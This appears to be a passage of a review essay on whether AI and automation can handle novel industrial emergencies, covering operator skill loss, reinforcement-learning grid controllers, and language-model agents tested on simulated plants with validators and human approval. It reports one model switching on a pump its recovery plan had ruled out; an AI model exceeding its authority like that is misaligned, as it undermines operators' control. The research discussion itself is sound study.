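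A common recommendation is to return some tasks to people from time to time. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, and SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation* says airlines should let pilots choose to fly with little or no automation between simulator sessions. A 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy supports the idea. They had people monitor an automated engine display while doing other tasks. Participants who took over the engine task for ten minutes midway later detected more automation failures than those who had left it automated throughout.

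That experiment tested attention over a few sessions and did not measure skill over years. Manual control of a healthy plant also gives little practice with an unhealthy one, and it can introduce errors of its own. Disabling a reactor's protection system for practice would be unacceptable. Regular manual work is therefore a plausible way to maintain knowledge of normal behaviour, which helps people notice abnormalities, but it can't provide experience of emergencies.

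Simulators can provide some of that experience. Bainbridge acknowledged that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, but trainers can use faults unfamiliar to the trainees. She recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems, and found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence the instructions lack. In a 2018 experiment by Annemarie Landman and colleagues, pilots who had practised on varied and unpredictable scenarios later dealt better with a surprising problem than pilots who had practised on predictable ones.

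In some jobs, people get this practice during their normal work. Dickerson and colleagues describe how airport baggage screeners in the United States get occasional training trials among the real bags, to keep them alert to threats they almost never see. A control room can't easily do the same, because a false reading during real operation might lead someone to take a harmful action.

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's criticism to training. They argue that training aimed only at uniform performance suppresses the variation that lets people adapt when a procedure does not fit. They cite the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software pushed the aircraft's nose down. The pilots could not have practised for this because nobody had told them the software existed. The paper's argument is conceptual, and variation can also do harm, but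 the crashes show that training depends on what the designers disclose.

Displays are the third remedy. Dickerson and colleagues found wide support for showing operators what the automation is doing, what is available and how to redirect it. The best evidence for a novel emergency comes from a 2008 study by Catherine Burns, Skraaning, Jamieson and colleagues. The study tested displays, built on Vicente and Rasmussen's principles, that show how the plant's functions and physical constraints are related. Licensed operators used these and two other kinds of display in a full-scale nuclear simulator. The new displays improved operators' awareness in scenarios that no procedure covered, mainly while they were detecting the problem, but gave no consistent advantage when a procedure existed.

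That is roughly the pattern a designer would want, although awareness is only the first step towards a good response. Displays also depend on working sensors, and Bainbridge warned that operators used to computer displays may struggle if they lose them in an emergency.

### AI assistance and the same problem

Recent writing on AI in industry often treats the trade-off as established. Johnson (2025), in a conference paper on people and machines in industrial work, cites the 2014 meta-analysis for the claim that more automation worsens awareness and recovery from failure. Given the results from licensed crews, that claim is too strong for control rooms. But AI can assist with tasks that earlier automation did not handle, such as diagnosis, so operators may lose practice they still get today.

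The clearest field evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths. The doctors, who were experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

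In a 2026 randomised experiment on how AI affects learning, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a test afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent, with the largest gap on questions about finding faults. This fits Bainbridge's view that people learn a system by working on it. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter, since those who asked it to explain ideas did better than those who had it write the program. These results may not apply to industrial plants, because the experiment involved programming and the test came straight after a short task.

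The sources that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed overwhelmingly recommended a moderate level of automation, in which the machine either waits for a person's approval before it acts, or acts, informs the person and leaves time to intervene. Most of this literature predates language-model agents. The recommendation also conflicts with the meta-analysis, which found the greatest risk at the point where a machine starts choosing actions. A machine that proposes an action for approval has already chosen one, so it is past that point even though a person makes the final decision.

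Human approval is useful only if the person can judge the proposal. Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if another way would be technically better. Laws that require human oversight are based on the assumption that someone can do this checking. An operator who spends years approving a language-model agent's proposals, and seldom has to work out an alternative, may gradually lose the ability to tell when a proposal is wrong.

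## Tests of learned controllers on power grids

Premise 3 of the argument is that AI will fail in novel emergencies because its training does not cover them. Much of the public evidence on learned controllers comes from electricity grids, because the French grid operator RTE publishes Grid2Op, an open-source simulator for training and testing such controllers.

### How a controller learns to run a grid

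Most of these controllers use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. Researchers call such a program an *agent*. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, describe a typical set-up, in which an agent runs a simulated grid for a month in steps of five minutes, or about 8,000 steps. Each step goes like this:

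1. The agent receives the *state* of the grid, which includes the output of each generator, the demand at each point, how close each line is to its limit and which lines are out of service.
2. It chooses an *action*, which may be to do nothing.
3. The simulator calculates the new power flows and updates demand and generation. If a line has stayed overloaded for more than two steps, the simulator disconnects it, which pushes its load onto other lines.
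4. The agent receives a *reward*, a number that says how good the result was.

The episode ends early, in a blackout, if the grid cannot meet the total demand or breaks into separate parts.

The cheapest actions are switching actions, which can relieve an overloaded line without anyone having to burn more fuel or cut off a customer. Suppose a substation connects two generators, producing 80 and 90 megawatts, to two outgoing lines that can each carry 100. If everything is on one busbar (the metal bar that joins equipment inside a substation), physics determines how the 170 megawatts divide, and line A might get 110 and line B 60. If the operator moves the second generator and line B to a separate busbar, line A carries 80 megawatts and line B carries 90.

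A substation with seven connected items allows 55 switching actions, and a large substation can have more than 65,000 configurations. With so many possible arrangements, no practical method finds the best one for a whole large grid, so operators mostly rely on arrangements that have worked before. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) suggests that an agent might find cheap options that operators currently overlook.

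The alternative is *redispatch*, which means ordering power stations to produce more or less than planned. It costs money, because somebody has to compensate their owners and pay for extra fuel.

The reward in RL2Grid combines three parts:

R = α × R_survive + β × R_overload + η × R_cost

The first part of the reward gives the agent points for every step without a blackout, the second rewards spare capacity on the lines and penalises overloads, and the third deducts the cost of redispatch and lost energy. The weights α, β and η set their relative importance. When a particular line fails, the agent has to find a response that scores well, because nobody has specified one in advance.

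### Five years of contests

RTE launched the *Learning to Run a Power Network* contest in 2019, and it ran every year until 2023. The first edition used a grid with 14 substations. Later editions used larger grids and simulated attacks, in which an "opponent" disconnects a line without warning and the agent cannot reconnect it for several steps.

The 2021 contest, whose theme was running a network "with trust", let an agent raise an alarm to a human operator within a limited attention budget. This comes closest to testing whether a system can detect when it cannot handle a situation. Without the budget, an agent could avoid missing any failure by raising the alarm at every step, but it would be useless to the operator.

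Suppose an agent runs 100 simulated months, ten of which end in blackout, and may raise 20 alarms in total. If it raised them at random, at least one would fall in the last hour before a blackout in only about one of every 300 repetitions of the whole test. If eight fall there, the alarms clearly carry some information about when the agent will fail. But a simple rule that raises the alarm whenever a line is badly overloaded might do as well, so the agent should have to beat that rule before its alarms count as evidence that it can detect its own limits. An alarm also has to come early enough for a person who has been watching the automation to work out what is happening.

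Many of the best entries combined learning with hand-written rules. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) traces one of these rules to a 2019 entry. The rule told the agent to do nothing unless the load on some line passed a threshold, and every later solution used a version of it. Some entries that placed in the top three used no reinforcement learning, only expert rules and brute-force search of possible actions. The 2023 winners used reinforcement learning with added rules. The contest results are therefore evidence about combinations of rules, search and learning, not about learning alone.

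### Small grids and large ones

In RL2Grid, Marchesini and colleagues tested three common learning methods with and without two such rules. One keeps the agent idle while every line is below 95 per cent of its capacity. The other uses these quiet periods to return the grid to its original arrangement, as human operators prefer to do. The table shows the highest average survival any method achieved, where 1 means a full month without a blackout. These results are for the easiest level, in which the agent chooses among 50 switching actions.

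| Substations | Unannounced line losses | Best result without the rules | Best result with one of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | No | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 36 | Yes | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 118 | No | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 118, with batteries | Yes | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The near-perfect score comes from the smallest grid, where no line ever fails without warning. On the larger grids the best agents lasted about eight days. They probably struggled more with the size of the problem than with unannounced line losses, since agents did badly on the 118-substation grid even without such losses. Marchesini and colleagues limited every run to 48 hours of computing, so longer training might have helped.

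The figures come from the training runs, and no data was held out for testing. They measure how well the agents learned the task, but give no direct evidence of how the agents would handle unfamiliar conditions.

Agents that had to respect explicit safety limits did worse. Even on the smallest grid, a method designed to keep total overloads below a set limit failed to control the grid and often exceeded that limit.

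### Looking ahead before acting

Zetto and colleagues got better results on the 14-substation grid with a controller inspired by AlphaZero, a program known for mastering chess and Go. When a line gets close to its limit, the controller simulates an action, then what might follow it, and builds a tree of possible futures. To decide which action to explore next, it picks the one with the highest value of

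Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average reward found so far after that action, and P is a neural network's estimate of how promising the action is. N is the number of simulations run from the current state, n is the number that tried this action, and c is a constant. Each time the search tries an action, that action's second term shrinks, which steers the search towards actions it has tried less often.

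The best version kept the grid running for 98.43 per cent of the month on average, compared with 91.80 per cent for a strong agent that did not look ahead and 10.5 per cent for doing nothing. It learned from the simplest reward tested, which was 1 if the grid was still running and 0 if not.

If the blackouts came halfway through the month on average, an average survival time of 98.43 per cent of the month means that about 3 per cent of months ended in a blackout. A real grid with that record would black out every two or three years.

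Zetto and colleagues say they held out 10 per cent of 1,004 month-long series of demand and generation for testing, but in a caption they describe the 101 series behind the results as training data. They averaged the peak performance of each of four runs, which tends to overstate how well a controller performs. If the series were held out, the controller handled patterns of demand and generation that it had not trained on, but the grid and its physics were the same as in training.

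Learning may have contributed little to this result. A version that searched without guidance from a neural network survived 7,220 steps, almost as many as the guided version's 7,250, and needed less training. Zetto and colleagues suggest that search and physics-based rules may matter more in grid control than what the agent learns.

*Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) compares its own learned controller with a program that simulates every available action one step ahead and takes the best. Both kept a 14-substation grid running for equally long. On a 36-substation grid with 66,978 possible actions, the learned controller earned 94.6 per cent of the other program's reward but decided about 200 times faster. Speed was the main benefit of learning, but even the slower program averaged less than a fifth of a second per decision,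 and the grid allowed five minutes. The difference in speed would matter more on a real grid with thousands of substations.

Premise 3 therefore has to be restated, because a program that simulates its options can respond to an emergency that was not in its training. Given an unfamiliar combination of line failures, it can test actions in simulation before taking one, as operators do mentally in Klein's model. But it needs an accurate model of the grid and correct data on the grid's present state, and either may be unavailable in an emergency.

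### A lost line and an unfamiliar grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested more directly what happens when conditions differ from training. Malik trained agents on the ordinary 14-substation grid, then removed a line at the start of each test episode. Some agents had a *safety shield*, a separate program that simulates each proposed action one step ahead and blocks it if it would overload a line. This kind of action validator does not need a list of dangerous actions because it calculates the consequences of each one.

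| Controller | Average steps survived, out of 200 | Highest line load, as a share of the limit | Average number of blocked actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Plain agent with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level agent with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The two-level agent chooses from a short list of broad moves and leaves the detailed checks to the layer below. The plain agent lasted 164 steps with no line lost, but only 50 with a line lost. This drop is a clear case of harm from distribution shift, and it supports premise 3 for simple learned controllers. The other two rows show that a better design can reduce or remove the harm, at least for this kind of fault. The shield did not guarantee safety, since lines still overloaded when it was added to the plain agent. A shield can block a bad action, but that may not save a line that is already overloaded.

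Malik then tested the agents on a larger grid that he had held out of training. The two-level agent with a shield and the plain agent without one both lasted all 200 steps, and their highest line loads were almost the same, at 0.87 and 0.88 respectively. Because every version passed, the test cannot show which design generalises better. The 200 steps also cover less than 17 hours, whereas RL2Grid's episodes last a month.

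These results need independent confirmation. The work is a single-author preprint that still contains an instruction to replace two of its figures. It does not explain how a neural network built for the small grid could process readings from a larger one, and the stress test used 20 episodes. The basic finding, that a plain agent does badly after the grid loses a line and that a physical check helps, is plausible, but the exact numbers are weak evidence.

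### When many operators use AI

All these tests put one controller in charge of the whole grid. On real grids, many companies make their own decisions, and controllers that work well alone might interact badly. RAND, an American research organisation, says that it ran thousands of simulations of "a working power grid" and that performance began to slip as more operators used AI.

The working paper behind this claim, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), describes a more abstract game between power generators and *load aggregators*, firms that manage demand for groups of customers. At each turn the program picks one player, who decides how much power to produce or take. Everyone loses if production and consumption do not match. The model does not include line overloads or cascading failures.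 RAND had not formally peer-reviewed the paper.

A player chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(T × u)

where u is the payoff and T determines how reliably the player picks the best action. Tapia and colleagues gave some players one of four advantages that AI might bring: more options to choose from, more frequent turns, fewer lost connections, or a higher T. They added one advantage at a time and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns for each setting.

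Only the wider choice of options caused a decline. AI let players choose any action instead of only those close to their current one. Suppose T is 1, two nearby actions have payoffs of 10 and 9, and a hundred distant ones have payoffs of 0. A player limited to nearby actions never gets a payoff of 0, but a player with the full range does about once in 300 turns, and the change of action may be so large that the next player cannot compensate. When only a few players had the full range, the total payoff stayed high in most runs. When more players had it, the total payoff rose faster at first, but more runs then fell to a much worse level and stayed there.

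The decline in the model comes from large random mistakes. RAND's summary says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, but the model does not represent understanding. Tapia and colleagues added the advantages separately, so they did not test the obvious case of an AI system that both considers more options and chooses among them more reliably. Their result is better evidence for limiting how far any operator can move at once than for a general danger from AI. With such limits, however, the players settled at a lower total payoff than in the best runs.

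Separately trained controllers could still interact harmfully. In the Iberian blackout, which involved no AI, plants that each followed their own settings raised the voltage for one another. A proper test would run many separately trained controllers on a simulated grid with real power flows.

### Faults that the simulator leaves out

Tests that use held-out months and random line losses present only new combinations of familiar faults. Learned controllers and search programs can handle some of these combinations without anyone writing a rule for each, which is more than people usually concede that automation can do. But the events all come from the same simulator, whose developers decided what could go wrong.

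Marchesini and colleagues list several ways in which the simulator is too simple. Its data are synthetic, its grids are small, and its random line losses are a weaker test than the one real operators use. Operators require the grid to survive the loss of any single component. On a 20-line grid, an agent that can handle the loss of any line except one would score 95 per cent on random single-line losses but fail the operators' test.

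A good score can also depend on which dangers the simulator contains. Zetto and colleagues found that their controller learned fastest when it received only the line loads, because voltages and other readings acted as noise. Using only line loads makes sense on a grid where overloaded lines are the main threat, but the threat in the Iberian blackout was high voltage, and such a controller would have had no sign of it. The whole cascade would also have fitted inside one five-minute step.

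Malik's tests also left out false readings. His agents received the complete and correct state of the grid, and his shield started its calculations from that state. If a meter showed half the true load on a line, the shield would approve actions that overloaded the line.

Researchers could test more serious kinds of novelty without waiting for a real disaster. One team could build a controller while another secretly added faults to the simulator, such as a stuck meter or a protection relay with the wrong setting. Somebody would still have to imagine each fault, but the controller's designers would not have foreseen it. Roth and colleagues tested human crews in much the same way when they timed a leak so that the written procedure would not lead the crews to it.

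To compare controllers with people, researchers would have to give human operators the same faults. The controller studies mostly compare programs with other programs or with doing nothing, so they cannot show whether a controller that survives 29 per cent of a month is worse than a person or whether the simulated grid is very hard to run. Asking a crew to make 8,000 decisions for each test would be impractical, but researchers could give crews a few difficult hours from each month. They would need to choose those hours before seeing where the controller failed, because almost any crew would look better than the controller in a test made up only of its failures.

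## Tests of language-model agents on plant faults

Designers can give a language-model agent a written description of the plant when a fault occurs, instead of first training it on a simulation, as the controllers in the grid contests required. In theory, this makes the agent better suited to novel emergencies. Researchers have begun to test such agents on simulated plants and a laboratory production line, mostly with small or old models.

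### How a proposed action reaches the plant

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, argue that language models are unsuitable as direct controllers. They can invent components, propose actions that the plant cannot perform or ignore the limits of the equipment. In the loop that the tutorial describes, the model therefore only proposes actions, while ordinary controllers go on running the plant. Suppose the valve that supplies cooling water to a reactor sticks almost shut:

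1. A monitoring program notices that the readings do not fit normal operation and reports a likely fault.
2. The agent's software looks up the equipment involved in a *knowledge graph*, a database of how the parts of the plant are connected, what limits apply to them and which faults affect them.
3. The language model reads the state of the plant, the suspected fault and the retrieved facts, and proposes an action, such as a lower target temperature for the reactor.
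4. An action validator accepts or rejects the proposal.
5. If the validator rejects it, the software adds the reason to the model's next prompt. Here the reason might be that the reactor would still overheat, because the stuck valve cannot supply more cooling. The model might then propose feeding in less material, so that the reaction gives off less heat.
6. After a fixed number of rejections, the software stops asking and the plant's engineered safety system takes over.

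Retries help only if the model's mistakes vary. If each proposal had an independent 50 per cent chance of being acceptable, four attempts would produce at least one acceptable proposal about 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). But a model that has misunderstood the fault may make the same mistake four times. Vyas and colleagues therefore recommend telling the model which limit its proposal would break, by how much, and which piece of equipment would cause the breach.

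A validator can check a proposal against rules or simulate it. Rule-based checks can confirm almost instantly that a valve exists and that a target temperature is within the permitted range, but not that the reactor can reach that temperature with its cooling impaired. To check that, the validator has to set a *digital twin*, a computer model of the plant, to the plant's present state and run it forward. Simulation takes longer, so it leaves time for fewer retries.

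A person can also do the checking. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an assistant for nuclear control rooms that requires an operator's approval when the estimated risk passes a threshold. This works only if the operator can still judge the assistant's proposals, which Bainbridge doubted.

The tutorial also recommends conventional automation over such an agent if existing rules already cover the problem, if the plant needs a response within milliseconds, or if only a few kinds of fault can occur. The agent is meant for situations between ordinary control and emergency shutdown, where an operator would normally decide what to do.

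### A simulated acetone plant

The most detailed of these tests is in *OperAItor*, for which Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) of Imperial College London simulated a chemical plant that turns isopropanol into about four tonnes of acetone an hour. Liquid from a reactor flows into a distillation column, where the acetone boils and leaves at the top as vapour. A condenser cools the vapour into liquid, which collects in a vessel called the *reflux drum*. Pumps send some of this liquid back into the column to improve the separation and take the rest away as product. The plant is hypothetical, since industry normally runs this reaction in the gas phase at much higher temperatures.

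Eight feedback loops hold the plant steady, and 22 alarms warn of trouble. The plant also has 11 *interlocks*, automatic rules that force equipment into a set position when a measurement passes a limit, and six of them also stop the plant. Five pumps each have a standby that somebody has to start.

An agent can change the target of a feedback loop, change the feed rate, start a standby pump, operate certain auxiliary equipment, or do nothing. It can combine up to three commands in one plan, but it cannot alter or override the interlocks.

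Vyas and Mercangöz built 20 scenarios from ten faults, including stopped pumps, a heater stuck at full output, a leaking drum and a pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar too low. Ten scenarios have one fault, seven have two, and three have three. For each scenario, they found when the plant would stop if nobody intervened, then scheduled every fault to end at least ten minutes after that. The agent had to keep the plant running until the faults ended and leave it in a state from which it could recover. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

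A stop in this benchmark usually means an interlock shut the plant down as designed. The scores therefore measure how well an agent avoids a shutdown, not whether it can prevent an accident once protection has failed.

### Five ways of checking an action

Every plan first had to pass a basic check that its commands existed and were within the permitted ranges. Vyas and Mercangöz then compared five arrangements:

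- no further check
- a *language-model judge*, which is a second call to the same model, asking whether the plan is sensible
- a digital twin that simulates the next 30 minutes and looks for a plan that restores normal operation, or at least improves on doing nothing
- rule-based checks on a form in which the agent has to cite its evidence, name the hazard and list the steps of the operating procedure
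- the same rule-based checks followed by a 30-minute simulation

The rule-based checks verify that the evidence is in a trusted record of plant data and that the agent is authorised to take the action. They do not predict the action's effects. In each arrangement with a validator, the agent could make up to four proposals per decision.

Each agent used either GPT-5 nano, a small model from OpenAI, or one of three openly available models: Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a stop.

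| Check | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Language-model judge | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Agents built on the first three models cut the number of stops from 18 to 7 each without a validator, and to between 5 and 8 with one, so almost all the improvement came from the agents rather than the validator. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be chance. They estimated that the agents with a validator recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of a $399,000 loss, but about 90 per cent of that loss is an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop, so the savings mostly reflect the number of stops avoided.

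The checks made a large difference only for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model. It had 7 stops with rule-based checks, 13 with no checks and 15 with the judge. A judge that uses the same weak model may well make the same mistakes it is supposed to catch.

The rules may have helped mainly by getting the small model to act. In the four scenarios where a single pump stopped, the unchecked agent did nothing, while the agent with rule-based checks started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Those four cases would account for most of the six stops that the checked agent avoided. Filling in the form, or reading why the software had rejected it, may have led the model to a usable command. Vyas and Mercangöz did not test the form separately from the checks, so the result does not show that the rules were good at catching dangerous actions.

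Checks mattered more in an earlier round, in which an agent using GPT-5 nano could intervene every five minutes while it detected a fault. It had nine stops without a validator, eleven with the judge, and five each with the digital twin and the rules. Checking should matter more when an agent acts more often, because the agent has more chances to do harm. But this round also used a different method of diagnosis and gave less explicit feedback, so it is only loosely comparable with the later round.

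### How an agent emptied a leaking drum

In one scenario of the earlier round, the reflux drum leaked. The unchecked agent lowered the target level for the drum, so the level controller drew out more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began. With no agent, it would have run for about 36 minutes.

The new target was within its permitted range, and the controller worked as designed. The digital twin led to a better plan, which reduced the feed and raised the target temperature at the top of the column. The column then needed less liquid from the drum, so the drum's supply lasted until the leak ended.

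Another failure took hours to develop. When the hydrogen vent on the reactor lost capacity, two versions of the agent, one unchecked and one with a judge, repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure target. Both kept the plant running longer than it would have run without them. But their changes upset the balance between the reactor and the column, and after the fault had gone, the drum ran low and the plant stopped. Both versions would have counted as successes if the test had ended when the fault did.

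More information did not reliably prevent such mistakes. Vyas and Mercangöz repeated six scenarios that GPT-5 nano had failed, adding material that included an operating manual and descriptions of how the process behaves. They also tried GPT-5 mini, a larger model. In several trials, both models kept proposing to pump more liquid from the drum into the column while the drum was running dry, although they had the relevant readings. This resembles the problem of Ryle's chess player, who had memorised the maxims but could not see which one fitted the position.

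### Four scenarios with no single remedy

Most of the agents failed in all four scenarios in which the condenser lost cooling. The condenser's effectiveness fell to a fifth of normal, so it condensed much less vapour. The remaining vapour raised the pressure in the column, while the pumps kept taking liquid from a drum that was hardly filling. In one scenario this was the only fault. In the other three a pump also failed, and one of these also had a leak and another a false pressure reading. Without intervention, the plant stopped 9 to 13 minutes after the first fault.

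Vyas and Mercangöz simulated each available action separately, starting from the moment of detection in each scenario, to find out whether any could have saved the plant. They tried starting standby pumps, changing the feed rate, changing the column's target temperatures, releasing gas and switching on emergency cooling. None kept the plant within its limits. The search program, which had a perfect model of the plant, then recommended escalation instead of another intervention.

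The four scenarios may still have been recoverable, because the search considered only single actions, while the agents could combine three commands and make further decisions later. For example, reducing both the feed and the heat to the column might work where neither is enough alone.

If no action corrects the fault, a controlled shutdown is the right response, and an agent that recognises this early has handled the emergency well. The benchmark gives no credit for this, so an agent that called for help at once would score the same as one that tried useless actions until an interlock stopped the plant.

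### A fault that retries could not correct

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on two smaller simulated plants. One moves liquid between four tanks in a fixed sequence, and the other is a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket. They ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The validator simulated every proposal. If the agent used up its retries, the reactor's fallback controller took over and the run counted as a failure.

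| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini, successes out of 10 | GPT-4o-mini, successes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks: pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Tanks: blockage | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: sensor fault | 10 | 6 |
| Tanks: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: deposits that reduce cooling | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck near closed | 10 | 4 |

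With the stuck cooling valve, GPT-4.1-mini found safe settings in every run, usually after about two corrections. GPT-4o-mini never recovered from a rejected proposal, no matter how often the software reported what was wrong. Vyas and colleagues conclude that feedback corrects occasional slips but not a systematic misunderstanding.

GPT-4o-mini made a different kind of mistake when the main pump in the tank plant was weakened. It always switched on the equipment that the recovery plan required, but it often switched on the faulty pump too, which the plan had ruled out. The freedom to improvise also allows an agent to exceed its authority, as GPT-4o-mini did here in a small way.

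The better model succeeded in 78 of 80 runs, which is impressive for the tasks it had, but those tasks left out much of what makes an emergency difficult. A monitoring program identified and located the fault for the agent. For the tank plant, the knowledge graph also listed the operating states the agent could choose from and the pumps and valves that belonged to each. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a digital twin can check an action only against faults that somebody has already modelled.

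### Events outside the written procedure

*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) reports a more direct test of what happens when instructions do not cover a situation. In 100 test cases on a laboratory production line at the University of Stuttgart, a language model read a log of events and had to issue the next command. The line has conveyors, sensors, storage shelves and a robot arm. The model's prompt described the equipment and the available commands, and gave a standard procedure for normal operation.

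The published percentages imply that about 68 cases followed the procedure and about 32 were exceptions, such as a missing part, a failed sensor or an abnormal request. A command counted as correct if it matched a reference answer, and people separately rated the model's stated reason on a five-point scale. The table shows the share of correct commands before and after training the models on examples from the production line.

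| Model | Routine cases, before training | Exceptions, before training | Exceptions, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 41% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87% | 50% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 3% | 91% |
| Qwen2 7B | 63% | 69% | 97% |
| Mistral 7Bx8 | 34% | 19% | 9% |

Before training, GPT-4o got every routine case right but fewer than half of the exceptions. This is weaker support than it appears for premise 3, the claim that AI will fail where its instructions and training do not cover the event, because one of the exceptions Xia describes shows a problem with the scoring. When a conveyor failed to move forward, the model ran it backwards for two seconds to clear a possible jam. The command counted as wrong because the reference answer was to alert the supervisor.

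Reversing the conveyor might have cleared the jam or damaged something, but the test did not measure the outcome. It measured whether the model's response matched the answer a person had written, and in this case the approved response to an unforeseen problem was to call a human. A model that readily asks for help could therefore score well on exceptions without being able to solve them. This might partly explain why Qwen2 7B beat GPT-4o on exceptions despite being much weaker on routine cases.

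After training, four of the five models got more than 90 per cent of the exceptions right, so they could learn what the line's designers wanted. But an event that resembles a training example is no longer very novel. Xia says such training is desirable only when engineers can characterise the range of inputs the model will receive, which they cannot do for a novel emergency. Training also made Mistral 7Bx8 better on routine cases, but it got even fewer exceptions right than before.

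The models are also older than the thesis suggests. The test first appeared in *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents* (Xia, Jazdi and colleagues, 2024), so the scores are about two years old and cannot establish how current models would do.

Training had a similar effect in a nuclear example. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model to change the power of a simulated reactor. When they increased the training examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the share of runs that ended within one per cent of the target power rose from 6 to 92 per cent. These were ordinary power changes, and Lee and colleagues say their results do not yet address abnormal operation or sensor faults.

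### How novel the faults were

The agents in *OperAItor* faced combinations of faults that they had not been trained to handle on that plant, but almost all the information they needed was already listed. In the main comparison, a program diagnosed faults for the agents using a catalogue of faults and their symptoms. It ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios and among its top three in all of them. The knowledge graph linked faults to symptoms, and actions to the equipment they affected. When a pump failed, a search of the graph could return the command to start the standby pump.

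A fixed rule could have prevented many of the plant stops that the agents prevented. When nobody intervened, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios. Seven of these involved the condenser or the leaking drum, and most agents failed in those. Three involved slow faults in the reactor. In the other eight, the main problem was a stopped pump with a working standby, so a rule that started the standby whenever a pump stopped might have prevented all eight stops. An agent with seven stops prevented eleven, perhaps only about three more than the rule would have. Vyas and Mercangöz compared their agents with doing nothing, not with such a rule.

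The digital twins also had information that no real validator would have in a novel emergency. The twin in *OperAItor* copied the simulated plant exactly, including the fault, so it could predict an action's effect correctly even when the agent had misdiagnosed the problem. If a pipe in a real plant broke in an unforeseen way, the twin would simulate an intact pipe and might approve a harmful action. Rule-based checks avoid this weakness because they make no predictions, but they cannot detect the harm either.

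The test included a mild form of false reading. The faulty pressure sensor gave the ordinary controllers wrong values, but the interlocks always used the true pressure.

The simulated clock also stopped while the agent was deciding. Average decision times ranged from 8 seconds for GPT-5 nano without a validator to 405 seconds for Mistral 7B with the digital twin. When the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, the plant stops in about seven minutes, so a 405-second decision would use nearly all of that time. GPT-5 nano with rule-based checks took 28 seconds, which would leave enough time.

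Vyas and Mercangöz have published their software, so researchers could use it to run a harder test. They could delete one fault and its remedy from the catalogue and the knowledge graph, leave the equipment drawings in place, and see whether the agent still finds the remedy. An agent that used a working pump for a new purpose, as the crew did at Browns Ferry, would be good evidence against premise 3. The present agents could not do that even if the model suggested it, because their list of commands does not include opening an unusual route between two pieces of equipment.

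None of these tests included human operators. The early AI program CES was at least tested on the same simulated leak as two small crews. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that people could also attempt their 20 scenarios, given the same information and time. Until some do, nobody can say whether seven stops is a good result. An experienced crew might not have coped with the condenser failures either, but it probably would not have lowered the target level of a leaking drum.

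### Small models and the current frontier

The models in these trials were far less capable than the best available by late 2026. GPT-5 nano and the mini models are cheap, fast versions, and the open models are small enough to run on a single ordinary graphics processor. Their failures are therefore poor evidence of what AI cannot do. But a stronger model might also fail, since GPT-5 mini repeated GPT-5 nano's mistake with the draining drum.

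ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, gives some indirect evidence about stronger models. It puts an AI system into small game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal, which the system must work out by acting and observing the results. People can solve all the environments. The best AI score was about 0.5 per cent when the foundation released the test in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that this model scored 62.7 per cent in September on the standard set-up it uses to compare models like for like.

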